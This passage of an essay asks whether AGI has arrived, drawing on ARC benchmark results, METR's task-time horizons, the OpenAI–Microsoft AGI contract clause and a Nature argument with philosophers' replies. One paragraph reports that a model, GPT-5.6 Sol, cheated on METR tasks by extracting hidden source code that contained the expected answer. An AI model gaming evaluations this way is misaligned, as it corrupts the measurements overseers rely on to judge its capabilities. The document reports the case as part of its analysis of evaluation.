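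Landgrebe and Smith (2026) try to supply such an argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They hold that human beings and the environments they act in are complex systems that no mathematical model can capture. Some of these systems are also non-ergodic, which roughly means that past averages are a poor guide to the future. They reject the reply that a large enough neural network can approximate any well-behaved function. They are right that this isn't enough, because it shows only that a suitable network exists, and engineers would still have to find it. But people don't have a perfect model of their unpredictable world either, so a machine could be wrong about the future as often as people are and still be as intelligent.

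Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, had already made a related criticism of the book in which Landgrebe and Smith first set out their case. He argued that they had shown AGI to be impossible in practice with current mathematics, but had not ruled out other kinds of theory, and that a machine might not need to copy human thought perfectly. A sound argument against current methods would still be valuable, even if it left AGI possible in principle, because it would give engineers a reason to stop enlarging current systems and look for a different design.

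## Measured progress on the ARC puzzles and METR's tasks

Many people who want to build superhuman AI expect machines to overtake people on one task after another. They argue that on any task with a scoring rule, machines' scores have risen for years as engineers added computing power, data and better methods, and that nothing about the human score makes it a natural place for the rise to stop. This argument doesn't depend on a definition of intelligence, just as nobody had to define locomotion to find out that a locomotive could outrun any horse by the 1850s.

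It does need the rise to continue and the tested tasks to be a fair guide to all the others. A locomotive, for example, could outpull a horse on rails but not in a ploughed field. Two measurement programmes offer evidence on both points. The ARC puzzles test how efficiently a system learns something new, and METR, a nonprofit research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete.

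### Chollet's definition and the first puzzles

François Chollet set out his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). If one person plays chess well after fifty games and another needs five thousand to play equally well, they have the same skill, but the first learned more efficiently. For Chollet, that efficiency is intelligence. In his formula, each task contributes roughly

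difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty is greater when the final test is less like what the system has practised. Prior knowledge is what the system has at the start, and experience is what it takes in while learning. A program that plays well because its makers gave it a million recorded games gets little credit, since those games count in the denominator.

As with Legg and Hutter's formula, the result of Chollet's measure depends on how somebody weights the tasks, and nobody can calculate it exactly. But Chollet considers only the kinds of task that people do. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, expresses doubt that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one manifestation of intelligence.

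The ARC puzzles are Chollet's practical substitute for the formula. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry, which keeps prior knowledge roughly equal among test-takers. In one puzzle from the first version, the starting grid is three squares by three, some of them coloured, and the finished grid is nine by nine. Wherever the small grid has a coloured square, the large one has a copy of the small grid, and the rest is blank.

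Language models did badly on the ARC puzzles at first, with OpenAI's GPT-4o solving about 5 per cent of them in 2024. That December the company's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, solved 76 per cent, and 88 per cent when it used 172 times as much computing. Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University found that people solved 64 per cent of a public set of the puzzles on average.

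The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 (2025) combine several rules or use symbols. In one, a key shows coloured shapes with different numbers of holes, and the test-taker has to colour every other shape to match the key shape with the same number of holes. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which limited computing power, solved 24 per cent, but commercial models soon did far better. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Accuracy percentages don't show this difference, which is huge if intelligence is defined as efficiency.

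### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, replaced the puzzles with games in the third version. A grid puzzle shows everything relevant at once. In a game, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains, the player also has to explore, plan, remember and work out the goal. One game, tu93, looks like a maze. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to learn how to move, then how to deal with guards, and then how to get past patrols that change position. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes six preview games, each with eight to ten levels that keep adding rules.

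The score on the ARC-AGI-3 games depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the games, lists other resources that an intelligent system should save, including time, computing power and risk, but measures only actions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

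ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, but this describes what people are able to do, not how the average person scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester would score 48 per cent.

| Test | People, on average | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64% | GPT-4o, 5%; o3, 76% to 88% |
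| ARC-AGI-2 | About 60% | Best 2025 competition entry, 24%; GPT-5.2 Pro, 54%; Gemini 3 Deep Think, about 85% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 48% (OpenAI's estimate) | GPT-5.5, 0.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8%; GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% |

The human and machine figures come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little. The ARC-AGI-3 scores in the last column all come from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows the model the screen, passes the model's chosen action to the game, and controls what the model can remember from one action to the next.

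In September 2026 ARC Prize published two results for Astra on the same day: 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action. The model can still see a record of its moves and any notes it kept, but when the record grows past 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part. With the Provider Adapter, the model keeps its reasoning and works from a summary when the history gets too long. OpenAI had tried the same two changes on GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

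The two figures for Astra also come from different reasoning settings. At the setting that produced 99.9 per cent, it scored only 54.8 per cent with the Standard harness. Memory seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning, because Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning set to "none".

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. That harness is also better for comparing Astra with earlier models. But the people who took the test could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing Astra with them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came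 from a different harness. The rise on the same harness, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, is still very large.

### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone, but not AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test's games are small worlds with fixed rules, no element of chance and definite goals, so even a perfect score leaves most human skills untested. ARC Prize wrote when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard for AGI in response to Astra.

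ARC Prize's researchers had wrongly expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, even in games the machines could solve. ARC Prize openly reported that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

Chollet has proposed a rule for when to stop making new tests: AGI will have arrived when people can no longer think of tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. This is better than no rule, but people might run out of ideas for such tasks while some still exist.

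*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the concern that ARC measures skill at one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. The switch from still grids to games makes this a little less likely, though all three versions use simple coloured grids. A more serious problem is that counting actions leaves out most of Chollet's denominator. Astra learned from an enormous amount of material before it played its first game, and its score doesn't take that into account. People also bring a lifetime of experience to the games, but nobody has measured that experience and Astra's training on a common scale.

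Astra needs fewer moves than people to learn these games but much more money, so the comparison also depends on which resource is measured. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game, not counting bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would be $188 a game even if the test contained a hundred games.

### How METR measures tasks in hours

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR measures length by the time a skilled person needs, and the model is usually much faster. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to more than twenty hours. One of the long tasks is to repair a language model after someone has scrambled the table that turns words into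 numbers.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates its length.

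Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The formula is

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. On a one-hour task the odds are 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. On a half-hour task they are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, so the model's 80 per cent time horizon is half an hour. On an eight-hour task they are 1 to 4, or 20 per cent. METR's software looks for the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

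| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures are rough estimates from an enlarged set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just under three hours to just over twelve.

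Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days, and for those released since 2024 it is 89 days. Some of this apparent acceleration comes from the new tasks, because with the old ones the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used. The time horizon was twelve hours in February 2026 and would have to double almost four more times to reach a working month of 167 hours. That would take about two years at the slowest of these rates and eleven months at the fastest.

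In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The software had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50 per cent near the longest ones, where there is little data to constrain it. A curve that is too flat reaches 50 per cent at too long a task length, which overstates the model's horizon. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

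METR's method can give a model a lower score when its record improves. When a METR researcher altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than fifteen minutes, its time horizon fell from twelve hours to nine. Without the occasional failure on an easy task, the curve of success rate against task length could be steeper, so it crossed the 50 per cent line at a shorter task length.

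The main problem in measuring frontier models is a shortage of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, none takes more than thirty, and METR has human times for just five of the 31. If a model passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to locate its 50 per cent point. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In a progress report for February 2026, it wrote that models had already nearly saturated its new task set.

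### Objections to the time horizon

An assistant that fails half the time may not be much use. In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, one of the method's main authors agrees that some tasks are not worth giving to a machine unless it succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. METR replies that the 80 per cent time horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50 per cent horizon. But the 80 per cent horizon is much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, it is just over one hour, compared with twelve hours at 50 per cent. To measure 99 per cent reliability, METR would need about 300 varied tasks for each range of lengths, which is more than it has in its whole collection.

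The tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained, have clear instructions, and produce results that a program can mark. METR found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the quality of the work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside AI companies to argue that the gap between these tasks and real work is enormous. He calculates that AI models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

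Part of this gap arises because METR timed contractors who start without any knowledge of the project. Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster, which would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. His comparison figures are also extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, not measured by METR. He argues convincingly that METR's hours should not be read as hours of ordinary office work, and METR says the same. He adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters expected. This would be a more serious problem for the trajectory argument if it continued, but it covers only a few months.

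Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge one model, but it means Sol's result isn't independent evidence for the trend.

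Errors in the human times affect METR's estimates of time horizons more than they affect the trend. METR thinks about 80 per cent of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. A systematic error in the human times could change a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent. This is because an error that doubles every horizon doesn't change how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used better workers on the harder tasks, which would affect the growth rate.

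Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found a different problem. Tasks that take a person thirty minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes, but above thirty minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending a system's time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may explain some of the rapid growth in time horizons since 2024.

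### From separate tasks to "exceeds human intelligence"

METR has found that time horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on seeing the screen. Its January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making a cup of coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Each of these figures compares a machine with people on specific tasks and is not a measure of the machine's intelligence.

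A defender of the trajectory argument can answer that low scores mean only a delay. A hundredfold gap is between six and seven doublings, which would take less than four years at the rate METR measured for 2019 to 2025. METR found similar exponential growth in the other fields it examined. If every field behaves this way, machines will eventually surpass humans in all of them, however the fields are weighted.

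But researchers tend to measure fields where AI is more likely to improve. METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, so a task that machines will never do is unlikely to be included. AI companies also make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for each success. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics. Benchmarks favour such tasks too, because a computer can mark them.

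Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, in November 2026. The new tasks include much longer ones and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are first results, so they cannot show how fast models are improving at such work, and these weaknesses may not last.

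The meaning of a time horizon gets less clear as tasks get longer. People usually work with colleagues on projects that last for months, while METR's original tasks are for one person working alone. According to the January note, the existing tasks do not settle whether a machine with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or without any help at all.

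Researchers have shown many times that a machine is better than people at a particular task. The claim that a machine exceeds human intelligence is an inference from uneven results across tasks. Making that claim now requires deciding how to weigh Astra's success at unfamiliar games against other models' trouble with a coffee machine. Predicting it for later requires assuming that the trend in checkable tasks will extend to the rest. Neither step is unreasonable, but both go beyond what has been measured.

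### Whether the human level is a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI is improving, but deny that passing the human level would matter much in itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between better AI methods, useful products, and adoption, meaning the changes people and firms make to use those products. They argue that adoption sets the pace of social change. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little at first. The big gains came after they redesigned their buildings and the work around many small motors, about forty years after the first power stations opened. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

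*AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The first nuclear test left no doubt that the weapon worked, and its strategic importance was immediate. If a company announced AGI, under any definition, businesses would still have to find uses for it, and governments would have no better reason to act than they had the day before. People might recognise only years later that AGI had arrived, as historians did with the Industrial Revolution.

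METR's results fit this account fairly well. Time horizons grew from minutes to hours without any sign of a point at which a model became human-level. That makes AGI a poor choice of endpoint, but the progress is still real and can be measured without knowing where it will end.

The argument about adoption is weakest for AI research itself, because only a few companies have to change how they work. I. J. Good had this case in mind when he predicted an intelligence explosion. Newsroom America reports that METR claimed in a heavily redacted November 2026 study that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. According to Naam, METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the speed-up, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of it. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic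 made METR remove the most important evidence. Even a real doubling would not show that the gains will continue, as Good's explosion requires.

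## Deciding whether AGI has arrived: a contract and a claim in Nature

People can measure how fast AI systems are improving without deciding what counts as AGI, but a contract whose terms change when AGI arrives needs a test for it. OpenAI and Microsoft signed such a contract in 2019 and revised their test at least twice before apparently dropping it in April 2026. In February 2026, four academics argued in *Nature* that AI systems had already reached AGI.

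### A definition based on paid work

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only answers questions would not qualify, however good its answers, because it isn't autonomous. The definition doesn't require a system to be conscious or to think anything like people do.

This definition has one advantage over a score like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who had to choose for themselves how much each ability counts. Wages and prices already show how much people value different kinds of work, so an economist could use them as weights.

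The wording is still ambiguous. "Most" could refer to most jobs, working hours or wages. A system that did all office work better than people but couldn't do farm work might count as AGI in Switzerland but not in Malawi, where most people farm. Unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, doesn't count.

Prices also change when machines take over the work. Suppose workers in a small country earn £100 million a year, and a new machine outperforms them at tasks that account for £60 million of it, so it counts as AGI. Employers then adopt the machine, and the price of those tasks falls by 90 per cent, to £6 million. The other tasks still cost £40 million, so the machine now outperforms people at only 13 per cent of paid work by value (6 out of 46) and no longer counts as AGI, even though it has not got any worse. Fixing prices at their level before the machine arrived would solve this, but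 somebody would have to choose which year's prices to use.

### What the clause did

In 2019 OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power. It thought building a product would mean changing its focus, so it licensed some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft instead. Their 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI in almost exactly the words of OpenAI's charter.

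By November 2023, OpenAI said on its website that its nonprofit board would decide when the company had "attained AGI". Microsoft's licences would not cover a system that qualified. VentureBeat asked lawyers about this arrangement in *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI*. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found it unusual but saw no legal obstacle. He foresaw a possible "big dispute", because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the nonprofit's mission. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected to the discussion itself because she thought arguing over who should decide would lend legitimacy to the claim that AGI is possible.

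The board's role as judge also proved fragile. Later that month it dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

The contract also gained a financial test for AGI. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to its report, quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), under a 2023 agreement AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the charter's definition, and notes that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Because the reported test refers to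 the *ability* to generate profits, someone would still have had to forecast them.

### The panel and the end of the clause

On 28 October 2025 the two companies changed the procedure again. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Under the new terms (OpenAI, 2025), Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI. The announcement didn't name the experts or give the criteria they would use.

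Meanwhile, the heads of both companies were playing down the term. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* notes that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" when the time came. This goal may be more useful to engineers than AGI, but OpenAI can't miss it if the company waits until then to define it.

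In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had arrived were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", in the words of both OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026).

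| Date | Test for AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter's definition, with OpenAI's board as judge by 2023 | Whether Microsoft's licence covered a new system |
| 2023 (as reported) | Also the ability to earn investors about $100 billion | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and a panel verifies it | Revenue share, research rights and some exclusive rights |
| April 2026 | Apparently none | Payments run to 2030 and the main licence to 2032 |

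Neither company mentioned AGI when it announced the amendment. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, inferred that the clause was dead, and the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* also took the new wording as an apparent reference to the clause. The inference is safe for the payments but less certain for Microsoft's rights to research methods, which the companies left out of the announcement, so a panel might still have to decide that one matter. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI's new statement of principles also puts less emphasis on a future AGI than the 2018 charter did, and more on the present.

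### Whether money rescues the concept

Lawyers often replace a vague idea with a precise one. Most countries treat people as adults at eighteen because no court could examine the maturity of every teenager who wants to sign a lease. Some people mature earlier or later, but age tracks maturity well enough for the rule to make sense, and nobody concludes from the rule that maturity is meaningless. The economic tests for AGI would make that concept usable in the same way if they tracked general intelligence.

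The charter's definition does this fairly well, because a system that outperformed people at most kinds of paid work would need a wide range of abilities. The profit test does it badly. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising, and nobody considers search advertising to be general intelligence. A far more capable system might earn very little if several companies had one and undercut each other's prices. The threshold makes more sense as a guarantee that the early investors would get their return before Microsoft lost access to the technology, which is reasonable to want in a contract but doesn't address what AGI is.

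The panel was a more promising idea. Experts might have recognised AGI without an exact definition, as juries do when they decide whether somebody behaved reasonably. But jurors start with roughly similar ideas of reasonable behaviour, whereas Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Joscha Bach disagree about whether today's language models are general. The verdict could have depended on which of them was invited. The companies have never announced that a panel considered the question.

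### The argument in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, who are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen, a linguist, had no contract to settle. They argued that current AI systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". The philosophy blog post Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their comment, and philosophers discussed it in the replies below. The argument runs roughly as follows:

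1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. Human beings have general intelligence.
3. There is no exact threshold, but people can recognise clear cases without one. A human being is a clear case of general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it.
4. People judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. A fair comparison applies the same standard to machines.
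5. By that standard, current systems do at least as well as many people whom everybody accepts as intelligent. They hold conversations at the level of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, and in some fields they perform like experts.

Chen and colleagues set aside the view that even humans lack general intelligence, calling it coherent but too far removed from most discussion of AI. Kenny Easwaran, one of the philosophers who replied, thought this was the important step, and he doubted their suggestion that Alan Turing would have agreed with them about humans. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, which can run any program, but Easwaran didn't think it obvious that Turing would have applied it to intelligence. The premise that humans have general intelligence matters because the argument compares machines with humans. Yann LeCun, who rejects that premise,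 could accept that machines now match humans and conclude that neither has general intelligence.

Much of the comment answers objections, usually by pointing to a person or an imaginary being with the same supposed defect. Chen and colleagues answer the objection that language models lack bodies by saying that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. When critics object that models invent facts, they reply that people have false memories and often assert them with confidence. Models need far more examples than children do, but Chen and colleagues argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took one. They also say that the Oracle of Delphi, like a model, acted only when asked. They reject the objection that models have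 no picture of the world because they think having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.

### Where the comparisons break down

Martin Peterson found the article convincing on the whole, but most of the philosophers who replied did not. Daniel Story noticed that the article's standard seems to shift. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by comparison with human beings, but then call it "anthropocentric bias" to expect a machine to do the human tasks that involve moving a body. Story argued that the radio alien may be highly intelligent, but that it lacks general intelligence as they define it if motor control is one of the core human abilities. Chen and colleagues could reply that motor control isn't cognitive, as Hendrycks and colleagues decided when they left it out of their score. That reply would be consistent, but it relies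 on a choice about what to count, and critics who choose differently aren't necessarily biased.

The first premise is harder to defend if one takes "almost all" seriously. In the scoring scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which any healthy adult does all day. This makes it harder to claim that the system can do almost everything a person can. It doesn't refute the claim that the system is intelligent, since a person with severe amnesia can still be intelligent.

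Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence requires autonomy, meaning the ability to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. He complained that Chen and colleagues merely assert the opposite with their comparison to Delphi, and he is right that it does little to persuade anyone who disagrees. A perfect oracle, which answers every question and never acts unprompted, would count as AGI for Chen and colleagues but not under OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to be "highly autonomous".

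The answer about false memories met an objection that researchers can test. Elisa Freschi pointed out that models make different kinds of mistakes from people. Another commenter added that a philosophy professor can usually say which parts of an answer she is unsure about, and guessed that her doubts would match her errors. He thought a language model's errors were completely unpredictable. That goes too far, because in 2022 researchers at Anthropic found that their larger models could estimate fairly accurately how likely their answers to multiple-choice questions were to be right. But models that can do this for multiple-choice questions may not be able to do it in open-ended work, where invented facts do the most damage.

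The comparison with the chess master works only for skills that both players have finished learning. If the rules of chess changed, the player who learned in a year would probably adapt sooner. By François Chollet's definition, that player is more intelligent. Freschi went further and inferred from the amount of data involved that a baby recognises patterns while a language model does not. That doesn't follow, because a system can recognise a pattern even if it needed a million examples to find it.

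### Whether performance can establish intelligence

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, rejected the whole approach, arguing that producing the right output isn't the same as being intelligent. He imagined an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to anything a person could type in a conversation. Nobody would call the table intelligent, although the people who compiled it might be.

Chen and colleagues would answer that people can judge one another only by behaviour. Maudlin replied that people also know the other person has a human brain, which makes it likely that a sensible answer came about in the way their own would. He compared this to a shopper who can recognise real fruit at a glance but should look harder after hearing that someone has been making convincing imitations. On this view, it isn't biased to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person.

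This is a good objection to the fourth premise, and the problem of construct validity supports it, since an exam result that is good evidence of a person's other abilities may be poor evidence of a machine's. Testing those other abilities directly would address the problem. The *Nature* argument needs that wider evidence, even though people require little evidence of intelligence from each other.

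Maudlin's table doesn't show that performance can never be good evidence of intelligence. He describes the step from behaviour to intelligence as an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for all the facts. The strength of the evidence then depends on what else could explain the performance. The table can't explain the performance of any real machine, because it would not fit inside the visible universe. Maudlin accepts that it is too large but thinks this doesn't matter, because language models show that a much smaller unintelligent system can produce good output. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he has to prove. Researchers can investigate that question by studying how a model reaches its answers, or by giving it problems unlike anything in its training data, and their findings might support Maudlin.

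John Searle's thought experiment raises a similar difficulty. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. People outside think he understands the messages, but he doesn't. Ali Hasan noted that the thought experiment conflicts with the claim that having a picture of the world requires only correct predictions, and that Chen and colleagues don't address it.

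How much these objections matter depends on what AGI means. If it means matching people across a wide range of tasks, then broad enough performance is AGI by definition, and the table would qualify if anybody could build it. If it means having a mind that works something like ours, performance is only one piece of evidence. Chen and colleagues start with the first meaning, but their conclusion sounds much more like the second. They compare the arrival of AI to the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin and write that humans are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence".

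### Claims of arrival in 2026

Several people in the AI industry also said during 2026 that AGI had arrived or nearly had. In March Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he thought it had been achieved. Fridman had asked about an AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang was claiming little, because he read the question generously. He pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to last, and imagined an AI agent making an app that became hugely popular for a short time. He put the odds of a hundred thousand such agents building another Nvidia at zero.

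A few weeks later, Musk defined AGI differently under oath. According to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), he said that AGI is when AI becomes "as smart as any human", that it was close, and that AI could be smarter than any human as soon as 2027. He had sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission, so he had a reason to stress the stakes. He also owned a competing AI company, as the judge pointed out to the lawyers.

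OpenAI suggested in September that AGI had arrived or was imminent with GPT-6 Astra. If the clause had ended in April, OpenAI could no longer avoid any payments by declaring AGI. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, even though it had succeeded at the foundation's games. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived long before Astra. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in a 2023 essay that it had arrived, because language models could already do things that nobody had trained them to do. He now describes language as an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can also do an open-ended range of other tasks. In people, language is more separate from other abilities, and some patients who lose it after a brain injury can still play chess or do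 mathematics. He argues that language models have no such division between talking and reasoning.

| Speaker | What AGI has to do | Has it arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Handle an open-ended range of tasks | Yes, by 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues | Almost all human cognitive tasks | Yes |
| Huang, answering Fridman | Build a billion-dollar company, even briefly | Yes |
| Musk | Be as smart as any human | Nearly |
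| ARC Prize | Learn any human skill as efficiently as people | No |

Huang and ARC Prize give opposite answers, but both could be right, because a system could build a popular app and still learn most skills less efficiently than a child.

### A destination with fuzzy borders

Geoffrey Irving of Britain's AI Security Institute has compared AGI to a destination with fuzzy borders, which is clear from far away and disputed on arrival. For example, a driver leaving Amsterdam for the Alps knows which way to go, but the passengers may later disagree about whether they have reached the Alps yet. Moving the border on the map won't settle their disagreement, but none of them concludes from it that the Alps don't exist.

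The comparison explains why the argument became so heated just as the systems became so capable. When Deep Blue won at chess, hardly anyone needed to discuss whether it was generally intelligent. Like Chen and colleagues' appeal to clear cases, the comparison also answers the complaint that AGI must be meaningless because nobody can define its boundaries.

Critics such as Alison Gopnik would say that people disagree about whether AGI has arrived because there is no such thing as general intelligence. The other view is that AGI is real but has a vague boundary. One way to decide between them is to ask whether the disagreement would end if AI kept improving, just as people who disagree about where Mont Blanc begins will agree that its summit is part of the mountain. A better system could satisfy both Goertzel, who complains about creativity, and Bach, who complains about how much reading a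 model needs. No improvement in output alone would change Maudlin's mind, because he disagrees about what AGI is rather than where it begins.

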